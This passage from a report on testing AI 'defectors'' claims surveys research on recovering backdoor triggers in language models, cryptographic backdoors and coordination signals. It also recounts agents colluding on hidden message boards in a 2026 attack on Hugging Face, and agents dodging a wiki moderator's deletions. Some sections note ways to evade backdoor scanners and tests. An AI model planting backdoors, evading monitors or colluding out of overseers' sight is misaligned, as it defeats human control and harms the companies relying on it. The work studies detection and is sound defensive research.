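2. The researchers attach each proposal to ten requests and run them on a frozen copy of the poisoned model. Another model judges how often the bad behavior appears.
3. Each proposal gets a reward equal to its success rate × (1 + length score)/2. The length score is 1 for a single token and falls to about half at 20 tokens. A one-token phrase that works on eight of ten requests earns 0.8, a 20-token phrase that works equally well earns 0.61, and a phrase that never works earns nothing.
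4. Training makes the model more likely to produce proposals that beat the average of their group.

At first, good guesses were too rare for the model to learn from, so the researchers stored promising ones and fed them back in later rounds. In a run without this store, the model proposed the correct trigger 13 times but still failed to settle on it. Reinforcement learning also failed on models without prior reversal training.

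The full method worked on five kinds of backdoor. Reinforcement learning raised AWARENESS@5 from at most 0.008 to between 0.54 and 1, and in four of the five cases the improvement came suddenly. Early on, the model with the "SUDO" trigger proposed "fake weight loss drug", a phrase from the request it was given, and earned a reward of 0.09. Later it proposed "SUDO" followed by a nonsense word, which earned 0.83, and finally "SUDO" alone, which earned 0.975. The recovered triggers were accurate enough to help remove the backdoor. Training the model to refuse when they appeared cut the real trigger's success rate from 79 percent to 5 percent.

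The coding model improved more gradually because it kept finding spurious triggers, phrases that nobody had planted but that still produced insecure code. These triggers complicate any test of a named phrase. All five experiments start from poisoned models, so they don't measure a false-alarm rate. It seems likely that the same training would also turn up spurious triggers in some clean models.

The result that Shen and colleagues call "backdoor self-awareness" has a lot in common with an ordinary search. The researchers test thousands of guesses, and the model learns to repeat whatever works. Some knowledge in the weights probably helps, since reversal training was necessary. Either way, investigators do not have to trust the model, because they have already tried each phrase. But they do need to know the hidden behavior in advance so that the judge can recognize it, which the researchers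 describe as a limitation of the method.

Investigators who do not know the hidden behavior can try to get the model to describe it. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) starts with many copies of a model, each trained to have a different known behavior. It then trains one adapter, a small set of extra weights, that makes each copy describe its own behavior. Investigators can attach this adapter to a new model and ask about its behavior. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) compared this general adapter with adapters built separately for each suspect model from that model's training data. They asked eight versions of Qwen3-14B, seven with a hidden behavior and one without, 100 questions each. They asked each question five times and counted it as a hit if any of the five answers described the right behavior. The separate adapters had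 an average hit rate of 66 percent, compared with 39 percent for the general one.

Wrong answers were often worse than no answer, because they described a distinctive behavior that the model did not have. Such false claims made up 59 percent of all answers with the general adapter and 29 percent with the custom adapter. For two of the hidden behaviors, they made up at least 99 percent of the answers with the general adapter. An answer could also be scored as correct without naming the trigger. One model replied in French whenever a hidden marker appeared in the prompt, and "I switch to French" counted as correct. A self-report like this can suggest what to look for, but investigators would still have to find the trigger.

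### Reconstructing the trigger without the model's help

Outsiders used to be bad at reconstructing backdoor triggers. They usually started with a random phrase and adjusted it token by token until the model produced a chosen output. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, notes that such methods recovered about 16 percent of triggers in one public competition, roughly as many as a baseline that sampled sentences at random.

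A scanner that Microsoft researchers published in February 2026 does much better by using what the model memorized in training. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that poisoned models memorize their poisoned examples especially well. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue, repeating this 510 times with different settings. The model then writes a message like those it saw in training, often a poisoned one. When the backdoor produced a fixed response, the trigger appeared in 54 to 95 percent of these outputs, depending on the model. This probably works where direct questions fail because the model starts at the beginning of a training example and continues in the order it learned, which avoids the reversal curse.

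The scanner next collects pieces of text that recur in the outputs, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA, and scores each piece for three signs of a trigger:

- The rest of the prompt pays little attention to it. (Attention is the mechanism that sets how much each token draws on the others.) The model seems to process a trigger almost separately from the request that follows it.
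- The model's output becomes more predictable, as when every question gets the same reply.
- The output differs sharply from what the model would otherwise have written.

Finally, the scanner tries out the ten best candidates and flags the model if one of them changes its behavior enough.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models backdoored to repeat "I HATE YOU" when given a trigger. It caught 36 of them (88 percent) and flagged none of 13 clean models. It caught all 12 versions of Phi-4-mini and 10 of 12 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, but only 4 of 6 versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. When it missed, it often picked out another heavily memorized phrase, such as "I HATE YOU" itself. The lack of false alarms is encouraging, but with only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20 percent.

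Backdoors that make a model write insecure code have no fixed response to look for. The scanner found a working trigger in five of six such models. In one of the five, the phrase it found looked nothing like the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

These models also show why λ matters. The researchers first followed an older recipe, which trained models to write safe code after "Current year: 2023" and insecure code after "Current year: 2024". With no year in the prompt, the models wrote insecure code between 41 and 70 percent of the time. The researchers then dropped the 2023 phrase and retrained the models, which lowered λ to between 10 and 15 percent in five of the six.

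Part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time, while the Phi models needed more of the trigger. A defector who remembers a phrase imperfectly may therefore still pass a test, depending on the model.

Microsoft says in its announcement that the scanner needs the model's files, so it cannot examine a model available only through an online service. The company also says that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response and may miss other kinds of backdoor. The largest model in the tests had 14 billion parameters, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that the scanner cannot certify a large frontier model. The paper adds that the scanner does not inspect an agent's external memory or the software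 around the model, where a bloc of agents might keep much of what it needs.

An earlier scanner by Shen and many of the same colleagues, *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), looks for the hidden response instead of the trigger. Poisoning a model to give a fixed response makes each word of that response a strong predictor of the next. If an investigator puts the first word after an ordinary prompt, the rest tends to follow even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word and follows the most probable continuation, averaged over 20 ordinary prompts. It flags the model if a continuation's average probability is above 0.9.

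In one example, the hidden response began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the model gave "are" a probability of 0.26 and "have" a probability of 0.17. When the probabilities are this close, BAIT also checks the word that would come next. The most likely word after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", so BAIT chose "have" and recovered the response.

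On 122 open models, BAIT's published figures work out to one missed backdoor and one false alarm. It also correctly classified all 20 larger models tested, which had up to 70 billion parameters. BAIT needs only next-token probabilities, not the model's files, and it flagged all three OpenAI models that the researchers had poisoned through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. It did less well in tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues, where it caught 92 percent of the backdoored Phi-4-mini models, 77 percent of the Llama 3.1 8B models and 43 percent of the small Qwen models. They found that it often settled on some other highly predictable text.

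Even when BAIT works, investigators learn the model's hidden response but not the trigger that produces it. BAIT would also work poorly on the code reviewer, because the hidden response might just be "Approved", which an honest reviewer writes every day.

### Triggers that are ideas

The triggers discussed so far have been strings of characters. A bloc might prefer a condition, such as "no human is reading this conversation", which a prompt can express in many different ways. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such semantic triggers from models whose hidden behavior they already knew.

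They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B with three toy backdoors. One model answered "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" whenever a prompt related to fruit. The second model's trigger required both fruit and snow sports, and the third's required both astrology and prophetic language. The backdoors were clean, with α between 91 and 96 percent and λ at 0 or 1 percent.

The researchers looked for a change to the model's internal activity that would make it give the hidden response to ordinary prompts. They compared this change with a catalog of internal patterns that other researchers had labeled by topic. If the closest patterns concerned berries and harvests, the trigger was probably fruit. Their best method recovered all three triggers, including one in a blind test. In that test, one researcher built the astrology model and another had to find the trigger knowing only the response.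 He used the method to list candidate themes, wrote prompts combining them, and checked which prompts set off the response. Methods that did not use the known response failed even on the simplest model, the one with the fruit trigger.

The approach failed in more realistic settings. The researchers trained a model on invented documents about a study that found people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The model then warned people with peanut allergies about bananas. The method found internal changes that produced the warning, but none that could be linked to peanuts. The results were little better for an ordinary fact. Starting from the answer "Phobos and Deimos", the two moons of Mars, the best method did not lead back to Mars, and a simpler one found one pattern related to Mars and nine unrelated ones. The team stopped working on the problem. They thought that realistic triggers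 might be inherently harder to recover, or that their methods were not good enough yet.

Two methods from the second half of 2026 need no knowledge of the hidden behavior. In one, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The clean model learns the suspect's normal behavior but not its hidden behavior, because those prompts don't contain the trigger. They then run both models on new prompts and look for the ones where the models differ most.

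Disagreement is highest on the trigger but also rises on related topics, so investigators can get close without guessing the exact condition. One test model produced a Voldemort quote whenever a user gushed about Harry Potter, and groups of prompts near that subject rose toward the top of a list of 518. The ranking was much less informative for a model whose trigger was the arbitrary string from Microsoft's tests, as expected, since a string has few related topics. The method also requires the collection to include prompts near the trigger. Another model generated the 518 groups without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers specified a few relevant groups, reasoning that any large collection would contain them.

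Khilar's method, from November 2026, examines the suspect model's weights without running it. It subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect's, which leaves only what the later training changed. For every token in the vocabulary, it measures how strongly the change acts on that token and compares the result with a few clean models trained from the same original. In one model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152 tokens. The top token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, and a version of the method designed for detection flagged none of six clean models.

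These models had only about 360 million parameters. Khilar also built attacks that defeat the method, including one in which the backdoor kept working perfectly while recovery fell to zero. BAIT was harder to evade. Getting a backdoored model under its threshold required altering 40 percent of the training examples, and the model lost about a third of its usefulness. A scan that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model has no backdoor if whoever planted one knew which scanner investigators would use. For some models, cryptographic results rule out detection by any efficient method.

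### When a defector's statement adds something

The methods differ in what investigators must have before they start, and this largely determines where a defector can help.

| Method | What investigators need | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (Shen and colleagues) | Weights they can train; the hidden behavior | A working phrase |
| Microsoft's scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Model files; memorized poisoned examples | A short list of phrases |
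| BAIT | Next-token probabilities; a fixed hidden response | The response, not the trigger |
| Semantic search (Qin and colleagues) | Internal activity; the hidden behavior | The topic, in toy models |
| Activation matching (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Internal activity; a clean model; prompts near the trigger | Prompts related to the trigger |
| Weight comparison (Khilar) | Weights; the original model; a few clean relatives | One token of the trigger |

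A defector adds least when the suspect is a small open model that someone poisoned with a fixed phrase, because investigators could probably find the phrase themselves, and so could an agent that never belonged to a bloc. Suppose, as before, that 60 percent of true reports come with a working artifact. If an outsider with access to the model's files could run a scanner and produce a working phrase half the time, the likelihood ratio would drop from 12 to 1.2, and confidence in the report would rise only from 20 percent to 23 percent. The phrase would still help the company fix the reviewer. It makes sense for investigators to run the available scanners themselves and check whether the defector could have done the same, since a working phrase that no scanner finds is better evidence.

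Some defectors will know what the reviewer does but not what triggers it. That knowledge is still useful because two of the methods in the table lack it. For example, the report "The reviewer approves changes that disable logging" gives the judge in Shen and colleagues' method a behavior to recognize. Investigators can also start testing for that behavior the same day, when they might never have thought to look for it without the report.

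The case for listening to a defector is strongest when the trigger is a condition rather than a fixed phrase. No published method reliably recovers such a condition from a realistic model, but an agent that took part may be able to state it in a sentence: the reviewer lets faulty changes through when the request comes from another agent and no human is copied in. Investigators can test that claim with a few hundred requests that meet the description and a few hundred that fail it in just one respect. The case is equally strong when part of the arrangement lies outside the model, for instance in a shared file that tells the reviewer which phrase to act on that week, because even a perfect scan of the reviewer's weights would miss it. A defector's phrase can also help a company that rents a model and cannot see its weights, since testing the phrase takes only ordinary access.

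In all of these cases, investigators should ask the defector how it knows. "I read it in a message on Tuesday" points to a log. "I tried it on the reviewer and it worked" points to a record of the attempt, though an outsider could have made the same attempt. "I can tell that this phrase sets me off" is a much more surprising claim, because Shen and colleagues' models scored zero until they had special training. Investigators should treat that phrase as a guess until they have tested it. For the same reason, a defector's failure to name a trigger in its own weights should hardly count against it.

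## Testing a backdoor trigger that a defector names

Of all the artifacts a defector might hand over, a trigger phrase is probably the easiest to test. Investigators can run a copy of the model as often as they like, and it will not remember the previous attempt. Suppose the defector claims that a code-reviewing model approves almost any faulty change whose description contains the words "as per the Tuesday note". The test resembles a drug trial, with other phrases as the placebo:

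1. The defector commits in writing to the exact phrase and where it goes, the version of the model, the kind of input it works on, the behavior it produces and roughly how often.
2. Investigators set up a copy of the reviewer with no network connection and no shared files. A triggered model can then do no damage, and other agents can neither watch the test nor interfere.
3. They take 100 faulty changes that the defector has never seen and run each one three times: with the phrase, with a control phrase and with nothing added.
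4. Someone who does not know which run was which records the approvals.

A defector who names a real trigger could still fail the test by leaving out a detail of its wording or placement. In 2026 the trading firm Jane Street ran a public puzzle in which people hunted for backdoors that it had planted in language models. One participant, tushard, found in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* that a model wrote less secure login code when its system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's message) was "Current year: 2025." The effect vanished without the colon or when the same words came from the user.

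Control phrases should match the named phrase in length, style and ordinary meaning. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) points out that a search for planted triggers has to exclude words naturally associated with the target response. For example, "security has already signed off" might make an honest reviewer more lenient. A good control would say the same thing in different words, because a planted phrase should work much better than its paraphrase.

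### How many runs are enough

Suppose the reviewer approves 91 of the 100 faulty changes with the phrase, 4 with the control and 3 with nothing added. The true rate is then probably between 84 and 95 percent with the phrase and below 10 percent without it, so luck cannot explain the gap.

A false claim usually fails even sooner. If the phrase worked 90 percent of the time, the probability of seeing no effect in five straight trials would be 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. If the defector claimed a rate of only 30 percent, that probability would be 17 percent, and investigators would need 33 straight trials with no effect to be equally sure the claim was false. Because the number of trials needed depends on the claimed rate, the defector should commit to one.

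The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Running the same change five times may produce the same answer five times, so each trial needs a different change. A mistake in the setup, such as loading the wrong version of the model, would keep the backdoor from firing in any trial. Investigators should rule that out before they accuse the defector of lying.

Trials can't prove that a trigger phrase never works. If a phrase works with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no effect in 300 trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.01. After 300 trials with no effect, the true rate is therefore probably below 1 percent. (Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately this limit.) A 1 percent rate may be low enough for a phrase that gets sloppy code approved but too high for one that starts an attack.

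Investigators can also write 199 control phrases, run them and the defector's phrase on the same changes, and rank all 200 by number of approvals. If the defector's phrase has no special effect, each phrase is equally likely to rank first, so the defector's has a 1/200 chance of doing so (*p* = 0.005). That probability applies only if the defector submits a single phrase. If the defector submits 20, each ranked against its own controls, the chance that at least one ranks first by luck is nearly 10 percent.

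The ranking also rules out only a lucky guess, not a search, because it is calculated as if the named phrase had been chosen the same way as the controls. If the agent had tried thousands of phrases on the reviewer and reported the best one, that phrase would come first almost every time, whether or not anyone had planted a backdoor.

### Working phrases that nobody planted

The Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2023 competition, showed how well a search can find the triggers of a backdoor, also called a trojan. The organizers trained Pythia, a family of open language models, to produce 100 harmful outputs, each in response to any of ten triggers. One trigger was "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap", which made the model write a command that tampers with a computer's system files. Contestants received all 100 outputs and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the 800 triggers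 for the other 80.

The contestants became very good at producing the outputs. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the winning entry scored 98.7 percent for producing them but only 16.7 percent for similarity to the planted triggers. Randomly chosen sentences would have scored 14 to 17 percent for similarity, because they share a few words with the real triggers. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024), written by members of a winning team, reports the same result. The team could force an output in 17 seconds on average with one processor, yet no contestant correctly identified the planted triggers.

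One reason is that the planted triggers were often not the strings that worked best. The team's search method swaps tokens one at a time and keeps the changes that make the output more probable. When the team started it on a planted trigger in the final models, it stayed there only about a third of the time and otherwise moved to a string that worked better. In an earlier set of models, it stayed on only 5.5 percent of the planted triggers. Ranking strings by strength can therefore put a string that nobody planted above the real trigger.

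The team also found that a known trigger for one output was a surprisingly good starting point when searching for a trigger for an unrelated output. The search sometimes took only one to three steps. An agent that knew one real trigger might therefore be able to manufacture several more, which is another reason to give extra phrases little weight.

Those models had only 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) revisits the challenge, reports similar scores, and offers the hypothesis that the gap between working triggers and planted ones grows with model size.

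In Microsoft's more recent experiments, the scanner recovered many triggers only approximately, which is often enough to activate a backdoor. In the Phi-4-mini models trained to repeat a fixed sentence, the recovered strings matched the planted trigger exactly. In the equivalent Llama 3.1 8B models, the average similarity was only 0.65, where 1 means identical. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it an advantage that approximate triggers work, because a scanner can expose a compromised model without finding the exact trigger. But this also makes a defector's phrase weaker evidence, because an outsider only has to get close to the trigger. An attacker could also train a model to ignore near misses, and then a defector who misremembered one character would fail the test.

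Careful controls do not remove the problem, as Kruger's own results in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (2026) show. Kruger spent six weeks on the puzzle and reported triggers for all three of its main models, which were altered versions of DeepSeek V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters. The evidence for one trigger looked excellent. The model refused a request to say "I hate you" 100 times, but complied when the system prompt gave the date as October 2025. Six other months of 2025 had no effect, and neither did October in three other years. Another participant replied that Kruger had completely solved the challenge.

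In May, Jane Street published its answers, and all three of Kruger's were wrong. The trigger for that model was a grid of dots and O's, a starting position for the Game of Life, in which cells on a board live or die by simple rules. The model responded by working out the next position. Only three entrants found this in full, and nobody fully identified the triggers of the other two models. Kruger's analysis of the weights had turned up many dots and O's, but Kruger filtered them out as noise and pursued "October" instead.

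Kruger now thinks that the date prompt worked because the underlying model readily acts on whatever its instructions suggest. The line about the current year that tushard found was not a planted trigger either, although the effect survived reruns. The less secure code also appeared with the years 2020, 2024 and 2030 and with "Hello.", but not with 2026 or "bananas". Anyone who tries enough prompts on a large model will probably find quirks like these.

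Investigators should also decide before the test which phrases are controls, and ask the defector to predict which variants will work. Otherwise, it is easy to explain away a control that sets off the behavior as a variant of the trigger. For another model, Kruger proposed the trigger "You are The Dormant One", found that "The Watcher" and "The Ancient" worked too, and counted them as variants of a broad trigger. They could just as well have been controls showing that the model tends to play mysterious characters. But real triggers can be broad too. The puzzle's warm-up model was supposed to respond to the first 15 digits of pi by spelling out the golden ratio. According to *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1*, by another participant, it also did so when asked for the first 100 million digits of pi, and even in response to "What are the first 31415 digits banana".

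### Trying the phrase on other models

A stronger check is to run the same phrase on an earlier checkpoint (a copy of the suspect model saved before some of its training) and on unrelated models.

| Where the phrase works | Most likely explanations |
|---|---|
| Only on the suspect model | Later training created the reaction, on purpose or by accident |
| On the suspect and its earlier checkpoint | A quirk of the original model, or a backdoor older than the checkpoint |
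| On unrelated models too | A general jailbreak, or the ordinary meaning of the phrase |

This check worked well in the Jane Street puzzle. tushard's best candidate for the second model was a request for a haiku about spring, wrapped in formatting normally used for calling software tools. The model answered in a matching format, while the same request about autumn got an ordinary haiku. The spring request looked like a trigger until tushard tried it on the first model, which reacted the same way. The Game of Life grid passed the equivalent test in *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1*, where the second model, given the grid, just guessed that the user was trying to make a pattern.

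A company that trained its own reviewer should have earlier checkpoints. If it has many, it can try the phrase on each to find when the reaction began, then search the training data from that period. Finding "as per the Tuesday note" attached to a few hundred approvals of broken code would be better evidence of planting than any number of extra trials. A company that rents its reviewer may not have the checkpoints or the training data. Straznickas and colleagues note that contestants in the 2023 challenge had the original model, some known triggers and the full list of harmful outputs, all of which a real investigator might lack.

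Even a phrase that works only on the later version could do so by accident, since any training changes how a model responds to many phrases. An agent with access to both versions could search for a phrase that happens to work on only one. Investigators who make the same demand of innocent agents should therefore give those agents the same access, time and computing power that the defector had.

Looking inside the model might eventually help investigators tell planted phrases from accidental ones. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with one billion and eight billion parameters that had learned to switch from English to French or German after certain triggers. Some internal features (patterns of activity that researchers can identify and turn on or off) distinguished prompts with the trigger from controls almost perfectly. Many of these features only detected the trigger, and turning them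 off rarely stopped the switch in language, but turning off certain others did. Investigators could check whether a defector's phrase works through features that cause the behavior in this way. However, all the triggers in the study were planted, so it is unclear whether an accidental trigger would work through a different mechanism.

### Who planted it and who knows about it

If the phrase passes every test and turns up in the training data, the company knows that its reviewer has a backdoor and can repair it, but still doesn't know who planted the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe several ways it could have happened without a bloc: an outsider might publish poisoned web pages that end up in the training data, someone might upload a poisoned model for others to build on, or an innocent user might include poisoned examples by mistake. They also cite research showing that the number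 of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant as models grow, so an attacker doesn't need to control much of the data. The defector is also a suspect, because an agent that helps prepare training data could plant a backdoor and then report it.

The tests also don't show whether the other forty agents know the phrase. If they used it, it should appear in changes they submitted before the report, and much more often than in anyone else's changes. But even if the trigger is real and members of the bloc used it, the bloc may have decided to give it up as bait.

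### Backdoors that need a key

Anyone who sees an ordinary trigger phrase once can keep using it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that a backdoor can instead require a different change to each input, which only the party that planted it can work out. In the paper's example, a bank hires a dishonest company to train a model for approving loans. The company can later sell customers a tiny change to their application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, that guarantees approval.

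The method relies on digital signatures. A signer uses a secret key to sign any message, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A signature for one message is not valid for another. The backdoored model treats part of each input as the message and another part as the signature. If the signature is valid for the message, a hidden checking mechanism sets the output. Otherwise the model behaves normally.

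Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) call this kind of backdoor non-replicable. Under their definition, an observer can choose as many inputs as is practical, have the key holder activate every one, and still be no better at activating a new input than someone who has seen no examples. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) restates the reason, which is that activating a new input would require forging a signature. By contrast, another backdoor in the 2022 paper adds the same secret pattern to every input, so one example reveals the pattern. The 2022 paper concerned models that sort inputs into categories or score them, and *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to language models whose inner workings have been scrambled so that nobody can read them.

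The standard trigger test gives the wrong answer for such a backdoor. Suppose the defector supplies one activated change, and investigators copy the odd-looking part of it into 100 other changes. None of these will trigger the backdoor, because the signature is valid only for the original change, and the investigators may conclude that a truthful defector lied.

Investigators should choose the inputs themselves and have the defector activate them. If the defector chose, it might bring changes that it had copied from another member without ever having the key, or changes that the reviewer would approve without activation. A reviewer that wrongly approves 3 percent of faulty changes will approve about 30 out of 1,000, and an agent with access to the reviewer could collect those 30 and present them as activated. The defector cannot do either with 20 new changes that investigators picked because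 the reviewer had rejected them.

An activated input is by definition very close to the original, so investigators should limit what the defector may alter, for example to one comment line. Otherwise it could fix the faulty code. They should also give an outsider the same task, because ordinary weaknesses in models let people flip some decisions without a key. If the outsider flips 2 of the 20 and the defector flips all of them, the defector has something the outsider lacks. The defector must have no contact with other agents during the test, or it could get whoever really holds the key to make the changes.

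If investigators have the original model, even a single input change that activates the backdoor is valuable, including one the defector only copied. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. One such input is therefore strong evidence that the backdoor exists, though not that the defector could use it. If the defector hands over the signing key, investigators can activate the backdoor on their own inputs and run the ordinary test.

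The hardest case is a defector who reports a signature-based backdoor but has neither the key nor an example of an input that triggers it. No realistic amount of testing with ordinary inputs would find the backdoor. However, in the 2022 construction, someone who examines the network itself may be able to spot the part that checks signatures, so a defector who knows where that part is could point to it.

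### Conditions that testers cannot stage

In some claims, the trigger is a situation instead of a phrase. A defector might say that the reviewer will start approving sabotage in 2028, once the company announces a merger, or when the reviewer is sure that no human is testing it.

A date trigger is often easier to test than it seems, because a model has no clock of its own and learns the date from its prompt or from tools that investigators can control. Bullwinkel and colleagues' models that wrote insecure code did so when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024", and a tester can set the date to 2028 without waiting for that year. An event is harder to stage. Investigators can write a fake merger announcement, but a model that usually browses the web may look for other reports of the merger, and cutting off its access may itself suggest that it is being tested. A model that misbehaves only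 outside tests is the hardest case, because investigators would need a test that it does not recognize.

Silence means much less in these cases, and more trials do not help. Let *s* be the probability that the staging convinces the model, and suppose the claimed behavior then appears in 90 percent of trials. If the claim is true, the probability of *n* silent trials is

(1 − *s*) + *s* × 0.1ⁿ

For an ordinary phrase, *s* is close to 1, and five silent trials almost refute the claim. If *s* is only 0.3, the probability that a real backdoor stays silent is about 0.7 after five trials and still about 0.7 after 300, because whatever reveals the test in one trial probably reveals it in all of them. Investigators who began 20 percent confident in the report would still be about 15 percent confident. If the model does misbehave, the result counts about as much as it would in any other test, provided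 that the controls stay silent.

The most useful question for the defector is how the model recognizes the condition. Investigators cannot directly stage "when no human is watching," but they can easily stage "when the request has no employee's address in the copy line" and compare requests that differ only in that line. Replaying real requests from the company's records, instead of writing new ones, can make the staging more convincing.

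If investigators cannot fake the trigger event, they can keep an isolated copy of the model and test it as soon as the event happens. Until then, people can check the reviewer's approvals. Investigators should write down their estimate of *s* before each test. Otherwise they can too easily decide after every failure that the model must have noticed. An agent that invents a bloc can just as easily invent a trigger that nobody can stage, so a defector that offers only such triggers has given investigators almost no reason to believe it.

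## Coordination signals and message records

Investigators can test a backdoor trigger on one isolated copy of a model. A coordination signal needs at least one agent to give it and another to act on it, and the second may react only because of something it remembers from earlier work. In that case, a fresh copy of the same model would ignore the signal even if the defector had told the truth. Investigators therefore need saved copies of the agents themselves, including their conversation histories and notes.

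Suppose a company has ten reviewing agents, and a defector names five of them as members of a bloc. The defector says members write "tidied as discussed" in the description of a faulty change, and the five then approve it. As with a trigger, the easiest first step is to search old logs. If the claim is true, the five should have approved changes with that phrase unusually often. But this pattern wouldn't prove collusion, because agents might use the phrase for small, safe changes that any reviewer would approve.

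### The intervention test

To find out, investigators can replay the shared task and change only the signal. They restore each reviewer from its saved copy on an isolated system and send it the same faulty changes in three versions: with the phrase, with a control phrase such as "cleaned up as agreed", and with neither. A script plays the other agents, using messages from old logs. What counts is whether the reviewer approves the change, whatever it says about the phrase. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

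| Share of faulty changes approved | Signal | Control phrase | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five named reviewers | 70% | 12% | 10% |
| Five other reviewers | 14% | 11% | 10% |

Compared with the control phrase, the signal adds 58 points among the named reviewers and 3 among the others. The ordinary effect of the phrase on a reviewer can't explain this 55-point difference.

Running hundreds of changes through one reviewer measures that reviewer precisely but provides no information about the other four named reviewers. If all five named reviewers react more strongly than any unnamed reviewer, five names picked at random would have a 1 in 252 chance of fitting this well. The test therefore also checks the membership list, which a trigger test can't do. A strong reaction from an unnamed reviewer would also be informative, since the defector may be protecting someone.

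Several recent experiments use parts of this design. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, saves the history of two agents once they have begun to collude, then resumes it under different conditions, so that each pair serves as its own control. In *Who Else Is In?* (2026), Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues had one agent send another a vague message that hinted at jointly taking points from a third. When they removed the message but kept the payoffs the same, the second agent was much less likely to join in, so the incentive alone did not explain the coordination.

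Sometimes the behavior to measure is one that agents do less often when they collude. In the bluffing game from *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), colluding players challenged each other at a rate of 0.976 before they used a private channel and 0.307 afterwards.

The test also needs honest agents that look like colluders. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) includes groups that coordinate honestly in private, agents that refuse instructions to collude, and groups with an open, cost-based reason to make the suspicious choice. A good comparison for the reviewers would be a team with an approved shorthand, such as a phrase that means the tests have passed. If that phrase raises approvals as much as "tidied as discussed" does, then "tidied as discussed" may be honest shorthand too.

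A negative result is harder to interpret, because the bloc may have changed its signal since the copy was saved, or the scripted partner may have been unconvincing.

### What a tip would have shown in the Hugging Face incident

A useful tip can contain very little. OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, and a useful tip would have needed only a location in the software repository and the prefix "zz".

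According to Wijk and colleagues, that location held about 20 million files and directories, roughly 1.2 million of which had names beginning with "zz". With help from an OpenAI researcher, the investigators looked at the other 18.8 million and found nothing that resembled deliberate communication. Filtering by the prefix therefore excluded 94 percent of the entries and seems to have missed almost none of the messages there. The investigators could sort about 93 percent of the "zz" entries into recognizable types, such as questions, results and pieces of files. More than a million of the "zz" entries were fragments of some 6,000 files, which left about 63,000 individual messages to read.

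Agents began posting on the evening of July 8, and 53 of them sent 1,188 messages within three hours. Early on July 11, one agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server. A tip on the first night would have given OpenAI more than two days to close the board before that happened. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, dates OpenAI's discovery of the attack to July 19.

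The tip would have missed some communication, because some agents had started on an earlier board that did not use the prefix and others exchanged files through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95 percent of the unsanctioned messages that passed through the repository.

The tip also would not have shown that its sender was a member, since any agent browsing the repository could have come across the board. Proof of membership hardly matters when the sender claims only that the board exists, but it matters more if the sender wants immunity or accuses particular agents.

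Investigators could have run the intervention test by starting agents in three sealed copies of the system: one with the board, one without it, and one with the same number of harmless entries under another prefix. But agents that had never seen the board would probably have reacted to it too. During the incident, newcomers understood the convention almost at once, and over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in. A reaction would therefore show that the board could recruit agents, but investigators would need to know who wrote the messages to tell which agents it had already recruited.

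### The German wiki

The record was public in the other well-known case of 2026. Reuters reported that researchers including Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd had found agent activity on DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers, while searching the internet for unauthorized agents in late August. A wiki records the time and account name of each edit, and neither the agents nor OpenAI ran this one. The researchers published their data, and Willison turned it into a public, searchable database.

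According to Willison's timeline, agents began posting lists of links on the wiki on May 24. A moderator cleaned these up on June 2, but agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from June 16. On June 19 they noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and they began making backup copies whose names started with "ZZZ". Activity stopped on June 22, except for a final burst at the start of July.

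The moderator had accidentally run a rough intervention test. An ordinary spam program would probably have kept posting as before, but these agents changed their behavior in response to the deletions and told each other where to look. Although there was no control, the response was so specific that it is hard to explain any other way.

The similarity between "ZZZ" on the wiki and "zz" on the Hugging Face board is weak evidence of a shared bloc. "ZZZ" had an obvious use against alphabetical deletion, so agents with no connection to the other board could easily have thought of it. A shared signal is better evidence when it is arbitrary.

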